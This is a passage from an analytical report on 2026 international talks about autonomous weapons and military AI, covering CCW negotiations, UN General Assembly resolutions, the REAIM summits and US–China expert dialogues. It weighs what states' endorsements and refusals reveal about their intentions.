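The group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a description that the US delegate said had "long eluded us". States are now less likely to mean different things by the term when they argue about these weapons, but the agreement does not make a planner less afraid of another state's weapons.

### The last fifteen hours

By Friday 4 September the agreement was in doubt. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most states supported. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also formally asked at least six governments for their support, which one diplomat took as a sign that it wanted the talks to reach consensus rather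 than collapse.

The parties reached agreement overnight, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026). The final text kept the requirement for control and judgment and the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. It no longer mentioned ethics, design and development, or whether systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

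Some of this had been visible on Thursday, when In den Bosch warned that one paragraph contained terms that some delegations did not recognise as part of humanitarian law, and tried to save it by explaining what they meant. The text that survived requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

On 26 September the Washington Post published an account of how the changes came about, based on three anonymous sources and documents it had reviewed (The New Voice of Ukraine, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*, 2026). According to the summary in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), the United States and Russia each had about ten legal experts rewriting the text in the last 15 hours of the talks, with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Other delegations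 had little more than half as many people, and the smaller ones struggled to keep up. One source called the process "a death of a thousand cuts". Besides the phrases on ethics and reliability, the text lost a requirement for a person to review AI-selected targets before an attack.

The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions. The main point does not depend on anonymous sources, because Austria complained on the record, in front of all the parties, that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States. The numbers of lawyers and the atmosphere in the room are less certain.

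Other states may also have had reasons to welcome particular cuts. Human Rights Watch objects that the final text covers only humanitarian law, while an earlier version covered all international law. India had already told the General Assembly, in its 2025 explanation of votes, that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. The public record doesn't show who asked for the narrower wording.

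### What the cuts told other governments

The American and Russian effort was a kind of credible signal, because a government that didn't care about a non-binding text would not have sent ten lawyers or lobbied six capitals over it. Other delegations could conclude that both states took even non-binding rules seriously and strongly wanted to avoid them.

They could conclude much less about how either state would use autonomous weapons. A careful military might delete "predictable and reliable" because its lawyers thought the words would create new duties, while a reckless one might delete them because its weapons were neither predictable nor reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful state would delete the words 60 percent of the time and a reckless one 80 percent. An observer who had thought the two equally likely would then put the chance that the state was careful at 43 percent,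 only slightly below the original 50 percent.

The American case is harder to interpret because the Pentagon was rewriting its own rules at the time. The Washington Post noted that some of the deleted clauses resembled requirements in the Pentagon's 2023 directive. Trump had ordered a revision of that directive in June 2026, due within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published one by late September. American diplomats may have been refusing to make an international commitment to practices their forces would continue anyway, or they may have been trying to allow for a looser policy. A new directive that kept the old requirements would be better evidence than anything they said in Geneva. If a careful state were twice as likely as a reckless one to publish such a directive, the observer's estimate of the probability that the United States is careful would rise from 43 percent to 60 percent.

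The United States and Russia worked towards similar ends that night, but this is poor evidence of trust between them. Both build autonomous weapons, and they can oppose the same restriction while assuming the worst about each other. The effect on smaller delegations may last longer. They had made concessions for three years to get particular sentences into the text and lost some of those sentences in one night, so they may be slower to compromise next time.

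### What nobody described

Russia, China, India and the United States all spoke at the preparatory committee in September, where they discussed the text, the law and the next mandate. None described any of its own weapons, how it had tested them, or what its forces had learned from using them. China's statement was a few sentences long and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

Non-governmental groups are the most likely to raise actual battlefield use, and Russia tried to limit what they could say. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia agreed to the rules of procedure at the opening of the meeting only on the understanding that these groups would speak on their specialities and not accuse states. It said it would treat the decision on the rules as void if they broke these conditions. The chair took note, promised to uphold the rights of delegations and moved on.

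Michael Horowitz, an early advocate of confidence-building measures on AI, warned in February 2026 that UN negotiations could drift from "on-the-ground realities" (quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, 2026). The September statements give his warning some support.

Two of the states wary of binding rules proposed discussing what governments do in practice. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, and called this a confidence-building measure that would be useful in itself. India wanted the group to discuss how governments were carrying out the agreed elements in their own systems. A rival could learn from such exchanges which tests a weapon had to pass and who could waive them, information that three years of drafting did not provide.

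Exchanging information might also become a substitute for rules. A state that wants to avoid a treaty can offer exchanges for as long as others will accept them, and can choose what to reveal. But states can pursue both exchanges and rules, since negotiators writing rules on testing would need to know how armies test.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh had to decide what would follow the expert group's mandate. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states jointly said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states in August 2026, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 a few weeks later. Of those 76, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

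France told the preparatory committee that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work with others on something everyone could accept. Panama doubted that another round of discussion was worth the cost and proposed cutting the talks to five days a year if the mandate did not change. The United States wanted a multi-year mandate with more sessions and specialised subgroups. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

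In a video message to the conference, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, but the parties did not agree to do so. On Saturday 21 November, after a week of talks, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

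Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could focus on either what it achieved or what it lacked. Her view has some merit, because the new mandate is for an accord itself, while the old one was for a list of elements that an accord might contain. Every major military power in the convention accepted this change in a year when the United States was at war with Iran and Russia with Ukraine.

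The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said the parties were putting the problem off for two more years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that states would be talking for the 14th year while the weapons were already in use. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, but they will not have started when he leaves office at the end of that year.

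The campaigners have the better case on rules. The parties still have not decided whether the accord would be binding, a question they also left open in 2023, and the states that opposed a treaty then can block one in 2028. The extension also gave Washington and Moscow roughly what they had asked for in September. The result is less clearly bad for trust, because the forum is no longer about to close and two more years would be long enough to try the exchanges on practice.

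### The General Assembly takes up military AI

Software that only advises commanders is largely outside the CCW group's scope. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, took the wider subject of military AI to the UN General Assembly in 2024.

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, 79/239, affirmed that international law applies to the technology throughout its life cycle, from design to retirement (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024). In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 165 states voted for it and only Russia and North Korea voted against (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and he published his report in June 2025.

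The second resolution, 80/58, followed in December 2025. It set up three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva on the report's conclusions and possible next steps. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, all UN members could take part, along with the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies, and officials would write a factual summary for the Assembly.

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Experts described how armed forces use AI, including the Maven system that helped US forces choose targets in Iran. Many participants worried that such systems speed up decisions, leaving people less time to judge, and that errors could lead to unintended escalation. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Participants agreed on none of them, but most thought further talks would be useful, as Klare reported in *UN Members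 Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

US officials could have answered questions about Maven better than anyone, but the United States did not attend. Other governments could hear what outside experts thought of the system, but could not ask its operators how often a person rejects its suggestions. China used the meeting to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). No American delegate was there to reply, so the other states were no better able to judge the accusation after the meeting than before it.

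### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025. The 2025 vote in the full General Assembly was 167 to 5, with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi also opposed (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

Donald Trump returned to office between the two votes. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, his administration said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and described the resolution as a first step towards global governance of AI and of American forces. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connects the vote to Trump's stated aim of winning a race for AI dominance.

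A change in American policy explains the country's votes on the two resolutions better than the differences between the texts do. The first resolution led to a report and the second created a meeting to discuss next steps, so a government could consistently support one and oppose the other. But the United States objected in its statement to the UN's role in general, and it later skipped a meeting that had no power to decide anything.

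The US delegation also said it welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN. This is hard to believe, because Just Security reports that the United States has suspended its work on the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a joint declaration outside the UN that it had led and many friendly states supported. It did send a large and active team to the CCW, which is part of the UN system, most likely because it can block decisions there but not in the General Assembly, where it can be outvoted.

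A state's vote against a UN resolution can be a poor guide to its view of the subject. In December 2025, the General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. Nine states voted against the resolution, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia, and 44 abstained. Yet the United States had affirmed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It may still have held that principle when it voted, and objected only to the UN demanding it.

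### Russia and China in the Assembly

Russia has opposed the military AI resolutions from the start, but it attended the June exchanges and submitted a working paper. It said it could accept a multilateral dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. It called the REAIM summits, to which it was not invited, "destructive", and it rejected any binding measures.

Russia suggested holding this dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, where all member states make recommendations by consensus. Earlier in 2026, the United States had objected to an agenda item on emerging technologies there, and the commission could meet only informally. Just Security raises the possibility that Russia's suggestion was mischievous. Russia could appear cooperative at little risk, because it could expect Washington to refuse and could block any outcome itself if Washington agreed.

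China voted for the resolution in 2025 and supported a new UN process in June. It also says it favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but abstained on the Assembly's resolutions about them in 2023 and 2025. Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would limit its military advantages. As long as the United States and Russia oppose a treaty, China can support one with little risk of having to sign it, so its support is weak evidence of what it would accept in a real negotiation.

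Russia attended after voting no, while the United States stayed away after voting yes a year earlier. Other governments learned more from Russia because they heard its conditions, saw them in writing and could ask about them. This made Russia somewhat more predictable, even if they trusted it no more.

### The vote of October 2026

Most states at the June exchanges wanted a new UN process, and many suggested an open-ended working group (OEWG). Several thought it should focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

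The timing was awkward because the disarmament committee votes in October and November, and the CCW would not decide the future of its own group until the second half of November. If the Assembly set up a large new process first, it might duplicate the older talks or draw states away from them, but waiting would mean a year's delay. Governments with small missions were also struggling to keep up with recent UN groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons.

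On 30 October the committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour, five more than in 2025. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). This goes further than a single informal meeting, but it is a weaker commitment than a working group with a mandate to produce recommendations. A separate resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

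The extra votes do not make up for an absent delegation. If the United States stays away, the dialogue can help the other states understand one another, but it cannot show them how American officials see their own systems. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make Washington and Moscow more willing to take part, because they could block anything they disliked.

### A permanent centre in Geneva

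On the last day of the June exchanges, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in October that all five major nuclear powers had contributed money to the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). They include the United States, which has refused to attend a UN meeting on military AI.

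The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a research institute can publish and hold meetings but can't instruct anyone's armed forces. A grant to one also costs a great power too little to reveal its intentions. The money does show that none of the five thinks its rivals control the centre, which may help the centre when it invites their officials.

The centre planned to launch a new forum on 22 October to bring together "actors from every relevant sector". Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. The centre's other projects include voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI, and work on how armed groups misuse AI. UNIDIR arranged consultations on the guidelines that week with defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors.

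The work with companies could bring more engineers into the discussion. But engineers work under secrecy rules and their employers have products to sell, so they may describe their systems no more frankly than governments do.

The centre's main advantage may be that it stays open. In den Bosch stopped chairing the expert group in September, and the delegates who worked with him will gradually move to other posts. A permanent staff in Geneva can keep the drafts, remember why a phrase failed and brief new diplomats. The new diplomats would learn what earlier delegations said about their intentions, but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

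## The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea had started discussing military AI outside the UN before they took it to the General Assembly in 2024. They held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. Seoul hosted the second in September 2024, and A Coruña, in Spain, the third in February 2026. Companies, researchers and campaigners also attend. Each government decides for itself whether to endorse the hosts' non-binding text, so a single state can't block the text the way it could in the CCW.

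### Who comes, and why

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted about 2,000 delegates in The Hague. According to *What does global military AI governance need?* (Javadi and Onderco, 2024), the programme had about 35 smaller sessions and 20 demonstrations of AI, besides the ministers' speeches. Companies had a hall to show their products.

The organisers invite so many kinds of people because most AI development is civilian. States accepted this point in REAIM's Call to Action (2023), the text from The Hague summit. Hoekstra (2023), then the Dutch foreign minister, called AI "as public as it is commercial" in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*.

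A mixed audience can also hear things that diplomats rarely say. In A Coruña, Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, said that the rule that a person must always trigger a weapon was out of date and no longer held even for conventional weapons. He wanted clear responsibility along the whole chain of command instead, as Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*. Other governments could learn something from his remark about how a NATO defence ministry thinks about its own weapons. At the CCW meeting of September 2026, the United States, Russia, China and India offered nothing comparable. But Dutch officials risk less by being frank, because the Netherlands is not the country that planners in Beijing worry about.

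Each summit lasted two days, so REAIM participants had six days together in three years. The CCW's expert group met formally for 30 days over a similar period. Six days is very little time to form a view of a foreign counterpart, so much depends on what happens between summits.

### Between the summits

UNIDIR ran five regional consultations before the A Coruña summit, following an earlier round in 2024. France, Kenya and Pakistan helped Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organise them. Kenya's Ministry of Defence reports in *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026) that the African consultations brought together 17 countries. Participants worked through an exercise on buying military AI, and UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) compares the assurances each region prioritised. This work is useful to an army that will buy its AI from a foreign company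 and needs to know what to ask, but it does little to change what the United States and China believe about each other.

The Dutch government also set up a Global Commission of experts (GC REAIM), which worked for 18 months with HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, as its secretariat. The Dutch prime minister announced the commission's report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), at the UN Security Council in September 2025. According to Ermert, the report contains a long list of AI systems that armed forces already use, including NATO's version of Maven and China's ChatBIT, a language model built on Meta's Llama. Such a list could correct some mistaken beliefs about who has which systems, especially for delegates whose countries have no large intelligence service.

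Only two of the commission's five core recommendations appear in the A Coruña text, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. States accepted that military AI should rest on law and ethics, and that national policies should guarantee human responsibility. They left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks the nuclear powers did not want conditions on their arsenals and that other states were wary of the cost of new institutions. The permanent dialogue is the biggest loss for anyone who hopes that repeated contact will build trust, because it would have kept people meeting even if no government volunteered to host the next summit.

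### Three texts

The Hague text has 25 points, most of them easy to accept. Its endorsers admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will do to warfare, and promise that people will remain responsible for decisions. They invite one another to write national strategies and exchange good practices. They also note that an army that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind. A government that wanted to arm quickly could therefore endorse the text without contradicting its own policy. Critics complained at the time that the text ignored AI-guided drones and the risk that AI could escalate a conflict, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

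In Seoul, the hosts offered REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024). It repeated much of what earlier principles had said, but Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* identifies two additions: that states should stop terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, and that people should keep control of any use of nuclear weapons.

REAIM's Pathways to Action, from A Coruña, is much more practical. It recommends that governments test each system for the particular uses they intend, train its operators before it enters service, review new weapons for legality and keep records that investigators can examine after an accident. It also lists confidence-building measures: sharing methods of legal review, joint tabletop exercises, visits to facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Most of these have qualifiers that let states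 opt out, such as "where feasible" or "where consistent with national security", and states are asked only to consider the crisis arrangements. The text does not mention nuclear weapons.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Shared concerns and invitations to study and exchange | Principles | Steps for testing, training, legal review, records and confidence-building |
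| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control over their use | No mention |
| Endorsing states | 57 or 58 | About 60 | 35 on the day, 45 by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Sources count the endorsers differently. Hoekstra announced more than 60 in The Hague, but Javadi and Onderco later counted 57 and HCSS 58. For Seoul, HCSS gives 63. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the text on the last day (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*), and RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, the same number that *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) gave in July.

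First-day endorsements fell by more than 40 percent from The Hague to A Coruña, but late endorsements reduced the drop to roughly a quarter. Some governments may have needed longer to get approval at home. Even so, about three-quarters of the governments in The Hague signed before they left, compared with well under half in A Coruña.

### The American declaration

On the last day of the Hague summit, the United States launched a text of its own, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Its ten measures are all addressed to states. According to a summary published by Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base, armed forces should give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life, make it possible to audit, and ensure that it can detect and avoid unintended behaviour. Senior officials should review the applications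 with the most serious consequences.

Javadi and Onderco think the launch of the American initiative surprised the summit's organisers, and that the United States wanted a coalition that shared its view of military AI and could put pressure on China. They suggest that the Hague text omits the initiative so that China could still sign. However, Hoekstra thanked the United States for the initiative from the stage.

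The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) records that 32 states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. By March 2024 there were 54, and the State Department brought 161 people from 60 countries to a two-day meeting, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The participants planned three working groups, which Harjani says were to deal with assurance, accountability and oversight. China had not endorsed the declaration.

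The work stopped after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Biden administration had held only one full meeting. The 54 governments may still believe in the ten measures, but they no longer meet to discuss them, because the United States had organised everything. REAIM also lost US support but still held its third summit, because other countries took turns as host. A forum that several governments run is harder to shut down by accident, but REAIM's survival does not show that any participant now trusts a rival more.

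### Beijing and Washington hold back

China endorsed the Hague text but recommended working through the UN. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) linked China's refusal to endorse the Seoul text to its passage on nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use with President Joe Biden, so that principle can't have been the whole problem. China may have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, from which it could expect something in return, rather than in a text that American allies had drafted.

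The A Coruña text had no nuclear passage, but China still did not endorse it. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said countries should give up their obsession with absolute military advantage, keep weapons under human control and support the UN's role in writing rules. The official summary of his remarks, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, gives no reason for the refusal. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, wrote that China refused because the principles were vague and could lock in a Western lead, and because China needed room to catch up. His complaint about vagueness is unconvincing because China had endorsed the much vaguer 2023 text. The wish for room to catch up is easier to believe, and China has consistently said it prefers the UN.

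The US government does not appear to have publicly explained its own refusal. Before the summit, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* predicted that Washington would not "pro-actively drive" the discussions as it had in the past. Washington's objection in New York, that the UN should not control AI, does not apply to a summit outside the UN.

The content of the A Coruña text is not an obvious reason either. Its provisions on testing, well-defined uses and auditable records also appear in the declaration that American officials wrote in 2023. The A Coruña text also mentions human rights law and visits to military facilities, and American lawyers may have disliked both. But the Trump administration had dropped the American declaration too, so the simplest explanation is that it had lost interest in international commitments of this kind, whoever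 drafted them.

### Why support fell

Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the A Coruña process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This is probably true of some, but the American declaration was also concrete, and 54 states accepted it when Washington was asking them to. A more specific text can also gain support. Austria and Ireland, the only EU members that did not endorse the Hague text, are both on Spain's list for A Coruña. Both are ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, so they may have found the earlier text too weak.

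Several delegates gave Waldersee a different reason, saying that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the fear in those weeks that the United States might annex Greenland. The lists of endorsing countries give this explanation some support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia endorsed the Hague text in 2023 but are missing from Spain's list. All five are on NATO's eastern edge and have strong reasons not to annoy Washington.

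They also have strong reasons not to limit themselves while Russia arms. In 2025 all of them except Slovakia decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the Russian threat. The two motives are hard to separate, and neither explains every country's decision. Finland left the mine treaty too, and Ukraine depends on American help more than any of the five, but both endorsed the A Coruña text.

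Summit fatigue explains less. The organisers had postponed the meeting from September 2025, as Bruun and colleagues note, and RSIS thinks the delay reduced momentum. Registrations fell from about 2,000 in The Hague to just over 1,500, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026). But governments still seem interested in the subject, even if they may be tired of signing documents at the end of summits. About as many came as in 2023, and in October 2026 the UN resolution on military AI by the same sponsors won more votes than ever.

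Lost trust is the explanation that matters most here. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to hold themselves back while their adversaries moved fast. He probably meant the assurance game described earlier, in which a loss of trust can reduce support for limits. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by arming even if it were certain that the other would hold back, so more trust would not help.

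It is hard to see which loss of trust would explain the timing, though. European governments already distrusted Russia deeply in September 2024, when about 60 states endorsed the Seoul text. The biggest change by February 2026 was in the relationship between the United States and its allies. The change in Washington is therefore the best-supported explanation. The more concrete text probably added to states' reluctance, because a government unsure of its main ally will find a list of practical steps harder to sign than a list of concerns. Nobody surveyed the 40 states that had still not endorsed the text by July, so this is a judgement from circumstantial evidence.

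### What an endorsement is worth

An endorsement commits a state to almost nothing. It has no legal force, and the qualifications in the A Coruña text would let a government endorse it and change nothing. Under the likelihoods used earlier for a friendly statement, an observer who saw a 50 percent chance that a state was careful would raise that to 53 percent if the state endorsed the Hague text and lower it to 33 percent if it refused.

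A state's refusal to endorse a text is weaker evidence of recklessness when many others also refuse. If careful states endorsed the A Coruña text half the time and reckless ones 40 percent of the time, a refusal would lower the estimated chance that a state is careful only from 50 to 45 percent, and an endorsement would raise it to 56 percent. China's refusal in Seoul may therefore have given its neighbours more reason to worry than its refusal in A Coruña, where many other states also refused.

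An endorsement can quickly lose its value. The United States endorsed two REAIM texts and wrote a stricter declaration within 19 months, but within another 17 months it had stopped supporting any of this work. A foreign planner who took those endorsements in 2024 as evidence about American policy in 2026 would have been wrong, because they reflected at best the views of one administration.

### Conduct since 2023

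Better evidence would come from what governments did after endorsing. The Hague text invited them to write national strategies. Kenya, for example, now has a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, and its armed forces have a centre for AI and cyber security. Kenya's defence ministry mentions both in its announcement of the next summit. But many governments have written AI strategies for economic reasons and would have done so without REAIM. The Pentagon had already issued its revised directive on autonomous weapons, one of the most detailed published procedures, a few weeks before the first summit.

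Two results are easier to trace to the summits. HCSS notes that the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI drew on the texts from The Hague and Seoul. In A Coruña, UN officials started work on voluntary measures for companies that supply military AI, and by October UNIDIR was consulting firms about them. The work on voluntary measures is real follow-through, but it concerns what companies do, and a rival can learn little from it about any government's intentions.

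Neither the Hague text nor the A Coruña text requires endorsing states to report what they have done, so an outsider can't easily find out whether, say, Morocco or the Philippines now reviews AI weapons differently from countries that never signed. If endorsing states published more of their procedures than similar states that refused, endorsement would be some evidence of how a state behaves. Until someone collects that information, a government has little reason to change its opinion of a rival because the rival signed.

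### Russia outside the room

The organisers have not invited Russia to any summit, because of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. At the UN exchanges in June 2026, Russia described REAIM as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on others, according to Just Security. Iran also complained about its exclusion from the first summit, as Javadi and Onderco note.

Attendance was broad, with 85 states at one meeting. Russia's criticism that the summits are narrow is more justified for the states that support the results, since at least 28 of the 45 on Spain's list are European and only four are African. South Korean officials said in Seoul that they wanted discussions that no single nation dominated. Rotating the host helps with that, but uninvited states still have no say in the text.

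The organisers also had good reason to keep Russia out. An invitation would have given Moscow a platform on responsible warfare a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and might have driven away some of the governments that did come. But without Russia, REAIM cannot correct misunderstandings between Russia and its neighbours about each other's military AI. When Brekelmans said in A Coruña that Russia was moving very fast, no Russian officer was there to ask about it. Nobody offered Russia the chance to sign, so its missing signature is not evidence of its intentions.

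### Nairobi, April 2027

After A Coruña it was unclear whether another summit would follow. On 19 June 2026 Kenya announced it would host one in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, the first in Africa. By October the date had moved to 14 and 15 April, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*. Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit and held regional meetings in 2024 and 2025, so it has more experience with the process than most possible hosts. Philip Thigo, its special envoy on technology, wants the Nairobi meeting to focus on putting commitments into practice.

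Harjani thinks the summit should stop treating a new text as its main purpose. He suggests working groups that would write guidelines on particular problems, a permanent forum with companies, or more training through the regional meetings. The working groups, an idea he takes from the suspended American declaration, would build the most trust because the same specialists would work together for months instead of two days. Engineers from different countries would also have time to ask each other how a test was done.

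The value of the talks would depend on who joined. China sent a delegation to A Coruña without endorsing the text, and Just Security observes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role. If Kenya offers no text to endorse, the United States and China will have nothing to refuse, which might make it easier for both to send people who know how their systems work. But outsiders would then have even less evidence of what the two governments had accepted.

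## Semi-official and unofficial dialogues on AI

Since 2019, a few dozen American and Chinese specialists have worked much as Harjani recommends for REAIM, with the same people returning to narrow problems year after year. They have no mandate and can't commit anyone to anything, so their talks matter only if what they learn reaches their governments.

Almost all the organisers describe their talks as track 2, meaning that no serving officials take part, but track 2 can be hard to distinguish from track 1.5. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) quotes an anonymous former senior US official who recalled a remark by "a Chinese official" at a track 2 meeting. The speaker may have meant a retired official, or a serving official may have attended, which would make the meeting track 1.5 in practice.

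### The main series

The best-documented talks are those between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, traced the talks to a Beijing conference in July 2019, where people from Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The two teams first met that October. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Xiao, Sun and colleagues count 14 rounds by June 2026. Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under President Biden, was leading the American team in early 2025.

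The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, spent two years consulting a wider group of academics and former officials from the United States, China, Europe and Latin America. It then published a draft *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. The organisation and the Tsinghua centre also ran four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

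American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper on testing military AI in December 2024, and INHR, a group that organises unofficial diplomacy, published it. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the white paper's 22 recommendations and mentions that Russians attended earlier meetings. Those meetings were one of the few places outside the UN where Russians could discuss military AI with Americans.

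Most participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are computer scientists. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the dialogues in October 2023, and London hosted the fifth round in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the scientists proposed limits on AI development at their Beijing meeting and worked on how to enforce them at the one in Venice. In London they called on states to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The dangers they discuss come mainly from AI itself or from private groups, so participants have little reason to discuss states' military intentions.

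Singapore's government launched a similar scientific exchange in April 2025. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They met again in May 2026 and published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) in July. An older U.S.-China track 2 series on the digital economy has also taken up AI. Its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, ended with joint recommendations to both governments. These appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

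| Series | Track | Who takes part | Meetings | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua | 2 | American and Chinese security and technology experts | 14 rounds, October 2019 to June 2026 | Parallel glossaries, policy papers |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, code of conduct | 2 | Academics and former officials from the US, China, Europe and Latin America | Two years of consultation | Draft code of conduct |
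| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and Tsinghua | 2 | Chinese and European experts, including some from companies | Four, 2024 to 2025 | Summary of outcomes |
| INHR | 2 | American, Chinese, Indian and European experts | Nearly two years, to December 2024 | 22 testing practices |
| IDAIS | 2 | Scientists and governance experts from several countries | Five, October 2023 to April 2026 | Joint statements |
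| Digital economy dialogue | 2 | American and Chinese former officials, academics and industry experts | Eighth round in October 2025 | Joint recommendations |
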